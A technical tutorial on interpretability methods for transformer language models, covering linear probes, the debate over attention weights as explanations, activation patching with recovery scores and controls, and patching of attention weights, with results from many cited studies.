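The library's attribution example contains an indexing mistake. It splits the chicken prompt's states into ten parts at each of seven positions and prints `3_attn_out`, the fourth attention layer, as the most important. The code finds the largest of all 70 values, then uses its index in the flattened list to choose one of the ten labels. `3_attn_out` is the sixth label, but the sixth of the 70 values belongs to the token embedding at " cross". To find what raises " road" after " the", the code should select the last position before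 taking the maximum.

Even a correct attribution covers only direct contributions, so an early head can score zero and still be essential.

### Linear probes

The lens and direct attribution can only show information in terms of next tokens. To look for another property, such as whether a subject is plural, a researcher can train a linear probe without changing the language model. The researcher saves hidden states from many texts with known labels, fits a score of the form w · h(l) + b on some of them, and tests it on the rest. For a property with several categories, the probe computes one such score per category.

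A high test score shows that a linear function can extract information about the property from the states. Later layers also read the residual stream through linear maps, so they could use this information, but the score doesn't show that they do. Suppose one direction in h(l) tracks sentence length, and every later matrix maps that direction to zero. A probe could then recover sentence length perfectly, but erasing the direction would have no effect on the output.

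A probe can also succeed by using something correlated with the property. If plural subjects tend to appear in longer sentences, a probe for plurals might be measuring length. With enough labelled examples, it may even learn to compute an answer that the model never did. Running the same probe on h(0) helps because it shows how much of the score comes from the token alone. The tuned lens reduces the problem by training on the model's own output instead of correct answers.

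A low probe score isn't conclusive either, since the information may be at another position or in a nonlinear form. As a course page from the Bau Lab points out, each probe also needs a set of labels chosen in advance, so it can find only what someone has decided to look for.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Attention weights look easier to interpret than hidden states because they show how much a head takes from each position. In 2019, three papers disagreed about whether a high weight on a word means that the word mattered to the output. Most of the models they studied used a recurrent network to produce one hidden state per word, a single attention layer to average those states into one vector, and a final layer to predict a label from that vector.

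In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) first left all weights unchanged and ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and by how much deleting the word changed the output. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between the attention and gradient rankings was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, this average rose to about 0.65 on both.

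They then changed the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. The clearest exception was in medical records of patients with diabetes, where moving attention away from a few words did change the prediction, probably because those words settle the diagnosis.

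*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested the weaker claim that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the states entering the attention layer, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the final layer. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in their main models, removing the largest weight changed the predicted class in only about 9 to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset.

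They also removed states one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the predicted class changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In models without this mixing, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better.

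Both papers suggest the same reason. Once a recurrent network has read the text, the state at "waste" also contains information from other words, so a weight on that state isn't simply a weight on "waste". The same is true of a transformer after its first attention layer.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with trained parameters, so no trained model might produce the weights chosen separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

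In one of several tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter set all attention weights equal. This reduced the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by less than 0.01 on two news tasks, so they dropped those tasks as uninformative about attention. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary anyway. The weights varied a lot on diabetes records without the diagnosis, which makes the weights that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

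In the most direct test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model, the adversary, to match the first model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. On IMDB, one adversary with clearly different weights scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. However, for a similar change in weights, the adversaries matched the original predictions less closely than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search did. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used weights from different sources in a simpler model that processes each word alone and averages the results. The table gives its F1 scores (SST is a set of film-review sentences).

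| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, so they do contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were poor guides on three. On diabetes, part of the gap may be because the adversary was a worse classifier, scoring 0.690 against the original's 0.775. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to produce different attention weights.

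Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace want a faithful explanation, meaning one that shows why the model made its prediction. They argue that if very different weights give the same output, the original weights can't be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention can provide one explanation among several, and that a plausible account is enough for some purposes. They accept that their own adversarial results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

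The faithful sense is the relevant one for causal questions. Jain and Wallace tested whether a particular output depends on a particular set of attention weights when the hidden states stay fixed, and found that the output often did not. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead used an adversary to test whether training could have produced another model with the same predictions but different attention weights. Neither paper studied a transformer with many heads and layers, so their percentages don't carry over to such models, but the same reasons for caution apply.

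### Decodable information that the output barely depends on

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared probes, attention weights and interventions on a task where the information needed for the answer is known. They trained small transformers on balanced brackets such as ([{}]), with 20 to 40 bracket types. The correct closing bracket depends on the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. Two other quantities describe the nesting. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, and distance is the number of steps between two tokens in the tree that the brackets form.

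The models had two blocks with one head each. The main measure was long-distance accuracy, which covers brackets that close at least ten positions after they open, and the base models scored at least 98.2% on it. These models normalise after each layer's addition, so their hidden states aren't plain running sums.

In the base model of width 64, linear probes on the output of the second block predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67 with the true values, and distance with a correlation of 0.35. The distance predictions had larger squared errors than always guessing the average, so calling distance "decodable" would overstate the result. Both correlations fell to between 0.18 and 0.38 on texts that were longer or more deeply nested than those in training. Depth was easier to decode in four harder versions of the task, where the probe explained 71 to 89% of its variance. The top of the stack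 was visible in the attention weights. At a closing bracket, the second attention layer put about 98% or more of its weight on the matching opening bracket.

Sharma and colleagues then removed the probe's directions from the hidden states. If the columns of U are r perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the new state is

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

Removing the depth directions caused no drop in long-distance accuracy on the harder versions. For distance, they compared the probe's directions with the same number of random ones:

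| Directions removed, out of 64 | Change in accuracy, probe's directions | Change in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Removing up to eight of the directions the probe found had almost no effect. Removing 16 or 32 caused large losses that varied widely between runs, so the finding that distance barely matters holds only when few directions are removed.

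Preventing the closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket in the second layer reduced long-distance accuracy on the harder versions by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection. One model trained from another random starting point did the matching in its first attention layer instead, so the task doesn't determine which layer does the matching.

They found a similar pattern in template sentences where the verb has to agree with the subject. When they blocked attention from the verb position to the subject in the second layer, accuracy fell to chance in three of four models. The fourth failed when they blocked it in both layers. They report probe scores for these models, but no test of removing the probe's directions.

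Despite these results, the bracket models may still use depth and distance. In a further test, Sharma and colleagues mapped the probe's directions through W_Q and W_K and removed the resulting directions from the queries and keys. Attention to the matching opening bracket fell by 0.778 with eight directions removed and by 0.890 with 32. They conclude that the decoded geometry is used to compute where the second layer attends, even though removing it from the residual stream has little effect on accuracy.

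That conclusion needs a control that they don't report. Removing a direction from a query deletes everything the query contains along it, including contributions from parts of the hidden state that the probe didn't use. Random removals did serious damage in the residual stream and might do the same in queries and keys.

Removing a direction can also have a weak effect because the same information is elsewhere in the vector. Another probe identified the top of the stack from the hidden states with 100% accuracy, but removing the direction it found did much less harm than blocking the attention connection. The logits are a function of the final hidden state, so that state must contain information about which bracket to close, and the removal must have left enough of it for the model to choose correctly.

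## Replacing hidden states: activation patching in the residual stream

In activation patching, a researcher repeats the France and Germany swap at every layer and token position and measures how far the answer shifts each time. The results show at which layers and positions the difference between the two prompts affects the output.

### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the steps with the prompts "The Louvre is in" (donor) and "The Colosseum is in" (receiving). Applied to hidden states, they are:

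1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers, here "Paris" and "Rome". Both must have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to the same position in the other.
2. Run the model on the donor prompt and save h(l) after every block.
3. Run the model on the receiving prompt without a patch and record its logits.
4. Run the receiving prompt again and overwrite h(l) at one position with the donor's state from the same layer and position.
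5. Let the remaining blocks compute from the changed state, and score the new logits.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each layer and position.

In TransformerLens the last three steps are a double loop:

```python
for i in range(n_blocks):
    name = f"blocks.{i}.hook_out"
    for p in range(n_tokens):
        def patch(state, hook):
            state[:, p] = donor_cache[name][:, p]
            return state
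        logits = model.run_with_hooks(
            receiving_prompt, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
        score[i, p] = (diff(logits) - d_recv) / (d_donor - d_recv)
```

The function `diff` returns the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the receiving prompt's answer, both at the last position. `d_donor` and `d_recv` are its values in the unpatched donor and receiving runs. Patching each block at each position takes 384 runs for a model with 32 blocks and a prompt of 12 tokens. The loop can skip the positions before the first differing token, where the two runs have identical states.

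Many papers call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the altered prompt "corrupted". Either one can be the donor.

### The recovery score

The last line of the loop computes the recovery score. With D for the logit difference,

R = (D_patched − D_receiving) / (D_donor − D_receiving)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and writing one clean state into the corrupted run raises it to 2. Then

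R = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75

A score of 0.75 means that the patch moved the logit difference three quarters of the way from the corrupted value to the clean one. At 0 the difference did not move, and at 1 the patched run matches the clean donor run on this measure. The score exceeds 1 if the patch overshoots the clean value and falls below 0 if it moves the difference in the wrong direction.

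If the two unpatched runs barely differ, the denominator is close to zero and even a small shift gets a large score. With a gap of 0.05 logits, a patch that changes the logit difference by 0.1 scores 2. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* by requiring a gap of at least 0.1 logits.

A patch can also score well by breaking the model. In the example above, a patch that wipes out all information about the two answers might leave their logits equal. The logit difference would then be 0 and the score 0.25, even though the patch transferred nothing. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow if-then rules in a prompt, uses the same recovery formula, but counts a patch as flipping the answer between A and B only if the two letters still have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

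### Why replacing every position localises nothing

In a standard transformer, the full set of hidden states at one layer is a bottleneck. Write h(l) for the states at all n positions together, and F for the function that block l+1 computes:

h(l+1) = F(h(l))

F, which maps h(l) to h(l+1), depends only on the learned matrices, the position numbers and the causal mask, and these are the same for two prompts of equal length. If a hook replaces h(l) with the donor's h(l) at every position, F outputs the donor's h(l+1). The same holds for each later block and for the logits, so everything after the patch is identical to the donor run. A sweep over layers therefore gives a recovery score of 1 at every layer, for any model and any pair of equal-length prompts.

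The short patching example in the TransformerLens documentation makes this replacement. Its hook returns the donor's whole tensor after block 5, so the output is the same as for the donor prompt, and patching after any other block would give the same result. A patch can give information about location only if it overwrites just some of the positions, as the loop above does. A full replacement is still useful for checking the code, since any score other than 1 indicates a bug or an architecture without the bottleneck.

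In some architectures, replacing the residual stream at one layer does not replace everything that later layers use. With full attention residuals, later layers read earlier outputs directly, so a researcher would also have to replace those outputs. In a model with parallel residual streams, all the streams would have to be replaced together. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes another exception in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes video. Its first three blocks each add features from the vision encoder to the stream, at a point after the block's input. The experiment shuffled the video frames and then restored states from the unshuffled run at the video positions. If the states are restored only at the input of the first block, the shuffled features can enter the stream again afterward. On this description, the earliest state that contains all the added features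 is the output of the third block.

The proof also covers only a single forward pass. When the model then generates text, each new token uses keys and values at every layer, and those from the first l blocks still come from the receiving prompt.

### Clean into corrupted, or corrupted into clean

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish denoising, which writes clean states into the corrupted run, from noising, which writes corrupted states into the clean run. If denoising a state restores the behaviour, the clean state was sufficient to restore it, and if noising a state destroys the behaviour, the clean state was necessary. Both conclusions hold only for the prompts tested.

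Suppose a component C produces the right answer from two others, A and B. The table shows what happens when the experimenter patches A alone.

| How C works | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Behaviour lost |
| A OR B | Behaviour restored | No effect, because B is still clean |

Denoising one component at a time misses both inputs of the AND gate, and noising one at a time misses both inputs of the OR gate. Patching C itself has an effect with either method and either gate.

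*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, found something close to the AND case. Writing the clean output of a single layer-14 head into a corrupted run had almost no effect. The study therefore restored the layer-13 state at the same position along with each head's output. It restored the full state for prompts with three numbers, but only one direction of it for prompts with two. It then measured each head's effect as what the head added beyond restoring the layer-13 state alone. OR-like cases arise when a second head can do the same job as the first, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 that take over when another head fails.

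A patched activation can also be sufficient to restore the answer even when earlier components computed the information it carries. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings, but denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the effects of everything before it. The same applies to a hidden state. If the clean h(20) at some position restores the answer, the necessary information had reached that position by block 20, but any of the first 20 blocks may have put it there.

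For hidden states at a single layer, the bottleneck property links the two directions exactly. Let P be some of the positions. Writing clean states at P into the corrupted run gives a mixed h(l) that is clean at P and corrupted everywhere else. Writing corrupted states at all the other positions into the clean run gives the same mixture, hence the same logits. If the patched logit difference is 2 in the worked example, denoising P scores 0.75 and noising the remaining positions scores (2 − 3) / (−1 − 3) = 0.25. In general,

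R(denoising P) + R(noising all other positions) = 1

At a given layer, a set of positions P is sufficient exactly when the clean states at the other positions are unnecessary. Denoising P therefore gives the same information as noising all the other positions, so there is no need to run both. Noising P is a different experiment.

### Causal tracing, and how the corruption changes the result

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known early use of patching on facts. The method uses the same prompt for both runs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and corrupts one by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower". It then restores clean states in the corrupted run and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. Meng and colleagues concluded that GPT models recall facts mainly in the MLPs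 of the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. This does not establish whether those MLPs are also the best place to edit a fact.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much such conclusions depend on the method. They patched the outputs of MLPs and attention heads instead of h(l), but the choices they compared apply to patching any tensor. One choice was how to corrupt the input, and they compared adding noise, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, with swapping the subject for a similar one, as in "The Colosseum is in".

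The experiment on factual recall used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when the subject was corrupted with noise, but the peak almost vanished when the subject was swapped for another. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. The paper does not claim that the noise result is an illusion. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

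Zhang and Nanda also studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads that do this task. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary", then restored one head at a time. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many of the known heads they found with each corruption when they measured effects by the probability of the right name.

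| Kind of head | Known heads | Found with a swapped name | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover: copies the answer to the output | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate token: detects the repeated name | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition: influences where name movers attend | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name mover: lowers the answer's logit | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction: looks for an earlier repetition | 2 | 1 | 1 |

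Each corruption method identified a different set of six of the 13 heads. With noise, this metric also gave one early head the wrong sign, making it appear to hurt the answer when earlier work had found that it helps.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces states unlike any that occurred in training, so that some heads stop working normally. Their evidence comes from the name mover heads, which put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name in clean prompts. After a name swap, these heads attend just as strongly to the name that is now right. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads gave a recovery score of 1.04 with the swap but only 0.49 with noise, so the noise had evidently damaged something besides the information those heads supply. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence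 tentative but recommend swapping tokens whenever a suitable pair exists.

The choice of token to corrupt matters too. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but found all three with nearly every combination of corruption and metric when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

Meng and colleagues restored several MLP layers at once. To test this choice, Zhang and Nanda compared the peak effect of restoring a window of layers jointly to the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. A peak from such a window therefore reflects the combined effect of its layers, and restoring any one of them alone may have a weak effect.

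### How the metric changes the result

The same patch can get different recovery scores from probabilities and from logits. In the worked example, if the two answers are the only options, the logit differences of −1, 2 and 3 correspond to probabilities of 27%, 88% and 95% for the clean answer. These probabilities give a recovery score of about 0.9, compared with 0.75 from the logit differences. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities therefore make some layers look decisive and others irrelevant when their effects on the logits are similar.

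In Zhang and Nanda's fact experiments, the choice of metric changed which token looked important. When they swapped subjects, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens if measured by probability, but only 1.22 times if measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by logit difference.

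Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. After the name swap, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, which is below the detection threshold of 0.027. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the right name had a probability of only 0.0005 before any patch, and neither negative name mover was detectable. Both were detectable with the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

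Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for these reasons. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most, but they advise computing several metrics, which takes almost no extra compute once the run is done. They warn that the logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, so it helps to check the two logits separately. Accuracy and other all-or-nothing measures are a poor fit for exploration because a contribution that falls just short of changing the answer scores nothing, while one just large enough to change it gets full credit.

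### Choosing what the prompts hold fixed

Patching can only find states that differ between the two prompts. If the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", states that represent "this is an English sentence" or "the answer is a place" are the same in both runs, and swapping them has no effect even if the model depends on them. To find where a model stores the language of the prompt, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest taking states from "Il Colosseo è dentro", which keeps the landmark and changes the language.

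Small differences in wording can isolate different properties. These are some of their variations on "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to":

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer becomes the name in first place | Both the answer's name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is a new name, still in second place | The answer's name, but not its position |
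| John and Mary … Alice | No name appears twice | Whether a name is repeated |

They recommend narrow changes like these for exploration. To test a finished hypothesis about which components do a task, they recommend varied prompts that change everything the components are supposed to handle.

Even a narrow patch can give an ambiguous result, because a hidden state holds many properties and the patch transfers them all. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies transformers that apply the same blocks repeatedly, notes this limitation of its own swaps. It looks for the specific outcome that the donor state should produce, since any kind of damage could lower performance.

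*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) shows why such a check is necessary. The study used Pythia 160M, a small model with public training snapshots. Early in training, the model gets the name task wrong more often than right, with an average logit difference of −0.753 between the correct and the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin overwrote the states at the second mention of the repeated name, in layers 3 to 5, with states from a prompt that had a third name there. This raised the logit difference to +0.200, but random vectors of the same length raised it to +0.167, so the rise alone does not show that the transfer succeeded.

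In the fully trained model, the logit difference was +3.790, and the two replacements lowered it to −0.333 and −0.336. The random vectors had about the same effect as the donor's states both times, so the donor's content explains almost none of the change. The change came from removing the original state, which hurt the answer early in training and helped it later. Without the random control, the early result could easily have been misread as evidence about the third name.

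### Following the answer through the layers

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, applied patching to three-digit addition in Llama 3 8B. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 347+286 = ", and the model's answer was a single token. Yan kept only prompt pairs that the model solved without intervention. At each layer, he overwrote either the state at the last token or the states at all other tokens, and counted how often the model then gave the exact sum from the donor prompt.

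| States overwritten | Layers 0 to 16 | Layers 17 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| All other tokens | about 0.99 | about 0.00 |

As with the France and Germany prompts, the architecture alone guarantees that the last-token row starts at 0 and ends at 1. The two rows are also partly redundant. Overwriting the last token in one prompt of a pair creates the same mixture of states as overwriting all other tokens in the other prompt, so if Yan tested the pairs in both directions, a rate near 1 in one row implies a rate near 0 in the other. The informative result is that the switch happens in the middle of the network and within a single layer.

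The change may look sharp partly because exact match is an all-or-nothing measure. A logit difference might have shown a gradual shift toward the donor's sum over several layers before that sum became the model's output.

Yan then set the attention outputs to zero from a chosen layer to the end. According to the text, accuracy survives when this starts at layer 17, but in the table, removing attention from layers 17 to 32 reduces accuracy to about 0%, while removing it from layers 18 to 32 leaves accuracy at 99.9% or more. The patching results support the table. The last token's state carries the donor's answer after layer 17 but not after layer 16, and only attention can bring in information from other tokens, so layer 17's attention must be necessary.

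Yan calls this the "result-writing boundary". The two experiments show that the last token's hidden state contains enough information to produce the answer after layer 17, but not that it already contains the sum. If the state held the digits of both numbers and later MLPs added them, patching would still produce the donor's sum and later attention would still be unnecessary. The results cover only one model and single-token answers.

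A similar shift from an earlier token to the last one appears in sentences. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", with a donor prompt that replaced "actor" with "linguist". In OLMo-2-13B, patching worked at the subject's position in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

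### Conflicting cues in program code

Abdelsalam and colleagues used patching to study how models handle programs in which a comment or name contradicts the code. They wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions each: one in which everything agrees, one with a misleading cue, such as "odd" in place of "even", and one in which the code itself has changed. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and made sure that every change took up the same number of tokens in all four. When cue and code disagreed, the models' accuracy in predicting a program's output was 39.7 percentage points lower on average. Many of the wrong answers matched what the misleading cue suggested.

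They then patched between the consistent and conflicting versions in both directions, which gave 720 sweeps. They scored each patch by how much of the logit difference between the two candidate outputs it recovered, and recorded the highest score over all layers for each kind of token.

| Position | Median best recovery | Typical layer of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| The changed tokens | 1.01 | 2 |
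| Other tokens with a score of at least 0.3 | 0.52 | 10–11 |
| The last token | 1.00 | 23–26 |

The values near 1 in the top and bottom rows are weak evidence of how models handle conflicts, because patching at the changed tokens near the input or at the last token near the output would give a value close to 1 on almost any task.

The middle row is more informative because nothing in the architecture requires a token that is identical in both versions to carry half of the effect in the middle layers. In one example with Qwen2.5 7B, the changed token was "odd" and the effect passed through a "0" in the code that tests for evenness. Such carrier tokens were rare, with a median of one per sweep, though a few sweeps had many, which raised the mean to 3.67. Their median score of 0.52 is partly due to selection, since Abdelsalam and colleagues excluded every site that scored below 0.3. They report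 similar results with cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5.

A repeat of the experiment used unit tests that the models had written. Each prompt ended just before the expected value, as in "assert compute(4) ==". Carriers also appeared among the tokens that the model had generated, typically at layers 11 to 13, which is deeper than the carriers in the original program (layers 8 to 10). The method shows which tokens hold the relevant information at which depth, but not which heads or MLPs moved it there.

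### Learning a graph from the prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Belief or Circuitry?* how a model learns a pattern from its prompt. They arranged 16 unrelated words as the points of a graph, either a four-by-four grid or a ring, and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long random walk from word to word. The model learns to continue with a neighbour of the current word. It may do this by inferring the shape of the whole graph, or just by copying steps it has seen in the walk.

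The patching experiment used 200 pairs of prompts with a context length of 1,400. Each pair had one walk on the grid and one on the ring, both ending at the same word. The patch overwrote only the hidden state at the final token. The score was based on the average logit of the final word's neighbours in the donor prompt's graph minus the average logit of its neighbours in the other graph.

| Layer | Recovery score | Contrast for steps absent from the receiving prompt |
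|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

Recovery of 0.987 at layer 30 of 32 is unsurprising, because little computation remains after that layer. Recovery of 0.598 at layer 16 is the stronger result, because the remaining half of the network could still have undone the patch's effect.

The right-hand column covers neighbours that the walk in the receiving prompt had never connected to the final word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take its rise above zero as evidence that the model does more than replay steps from that prompt. But the patched state comes from the donor run, where the model had read a long walk on the other graph. That graph has at most 24 connections, so the walk had probably crossed each of them many times. A model that only copied steps from the donor prompt could produce a final state that favours the same neighbours. The patch shows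 that the late state controls the prediction, but not whether the model learned the graph or copied the steps. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude from this and other experiments that the model probably does both.

They also computed a steering vector by subtracting the average final-token state over 1,000 ring prompts from the average over 1,000 grid prompts. Adding five times this vector to the state in new ring prompts recovered 0.449 of the contrast, averaged over layers 20 to 28. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector computed from shuffled labels recovered −0.006. Unlike the random replacement in Pythia, these controls show that the vector's content mattered.

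Adding the average difference vector at its original size recovered only 0.087, much less than replacing the whole state. A patch also carries everything specific to one pair of prompts, such as the neighbours of the final word, and averaging over many prompts removes most of that, which may explain the difference in recovery.

### Patching one of several parallel streams

In a model with parallel residual streams, a researcher can patch one stream at a layer and leave the others alone. Peng and colleagues did this in their four-stream model, using pairs of prompts that differed in one noun, verb or adjective. They found that patching streams 0 and 2 had larger effects than patching streams 1 and 3, and that only stream 2 still had a strong effect in the middle layers.

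The effect was measured as the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the patch, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. KL divergence doesn't show whether the output moved towards the donor's, so a patch that merely disrupts the model can score as high as one that transfers a word. Patching in a random vector of the same norm would have been a useful control too.

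A stream can also hold information when patching it has only a small effect, because the other three still hold the receiving prompt's information and may outweigh the patch, as in the AND case. Peng and colleagues' experiment with zeroed streams addresses this. For each pair of streams, the table gives the share of the damage that restoring one of them undid, averaged over layers.

| Streams set to zero | Restoring the lower-numbered stream | Restoring the higher-numbered stream |
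|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

In every pair, the two percentages add up to well over 100, so the streams' contributions overlap, much like the inputs of an OR gate. Peng and colleagues found no pair that needed both streams to recover the predictions. Stream 1 restored less than the other stream in each of its three pairs, consistent with its small effect under patching.

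## Replacing, blocking and freezing attention weights

To find out how information reached a position, a researcher can intervene on the attention heads that moved it. A head's output is the product AV, where the attention weights A determine which positions the head reads from and V contains the values at those positions. The researcher can therefore change either one without changing the other.

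### Splitting a head's output into weights and values

Call the donor run 1 and the receiving run 2. For one head at one position, A₁ and A₂ are the rows of attention weights in the two runs, and V₁ and V₂ are the values that the head averages. Take a text with two positions and values of one number each:

A₁ = (0.9, 0.1), V₁ = (10, 0)

A₂ = (0.2, 0.8), V₂ = (4, 6)

| Patch | Head output in the receiving run | Result |
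|---|---|---|
| None | A₂V₂ = 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 | 5.6 |
| Weights only | A₁V₂ = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 | 4.2 |
| Values only | A₂V₁ = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 | 2 |
| Whole output | A₁V₁ = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |

The donor's output is 9, but the donor's weights alone lower the receiving run's output by 1.4, and the donor's values alone lower it by 3.6. Replacing both raises it by 3.4. The interaction is the part of the joint change that the two separate changes don't account for:

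3.4 − (−1.4) − (−3.6) = 8.4

In general it equals

A₁V₁ − A₁V₂ − A₂V₁ + A₂V₂ = (A₁ − A₂)(V₁ − V₂)

which here is 0.7 × 6 + (−0.7) × (−6) = 8.4.

An interaction means that the effect of changing the weights depends on the values they are applied to. With the receiving run's values, switching to the donor's weights lowers the output by 1.4. With the donor's values, the same switch raises it from 2 to 9. The difference between these effects is again 8.4, so no single figure gives the share of the donor's output that comes from its weights. The recovery scores are −0.41 for the weight patch, −1.06 for the value patch and 1 for patching the whole output. Someone who ran only the first two patches might conclude that this head has nothing to do with the donor's result.

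The interaction is zero if the two runs have the same weights or the same values. It is also zero if the donor's values differ from the receiving run's by the same amount at every position, because both rows of weights sum to one. In a real head the values are vectors, so the interaction is a vector too. The nonlinear layers that follow can add further interactions before the logits.

In TransformerLens, these patches overwrite `pattern`, `v` and `z`. In models that share values between heads, such as Llama 3.1 8B, overwriting one value head changes the output of every query head that uses it. To patch the values for only one query head, a researcher can compute A₂V₁ and write it into that head's part of `z`.

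As with hidden states, the positions in the two texts must correspond.

### Inputs that give each patch its own answer

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, built inputs for which a weight patch and an output patch should produce different answers. They studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. Their small model applies its two layers six times. Its prompt lists the links of a ten-node graph in which each node leads to one node, then gives a starting node and a number of steps. After the six loops, they applied a linear map to the hidden states and ran the unchanged layers once more. They trained the map so that this extra loop moves one node further along the path.

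Suppose the donor run has reached node C, and its graph contains the link C → D. The receiving run has reached node A, and its graph contains A → B and C → E. Without a patch, the receiving run answers B. If the patch replaces only the head's attention weights with the donor's, the head should read the record for C in the receiving run's prompt, and the answer should be E. If the patch replaces the head's whole output, the answer should be D. Neither unpatched run answers E, so a patch that carries over the donor's answer can't produce it, and general damage is unlikely to produce it often.

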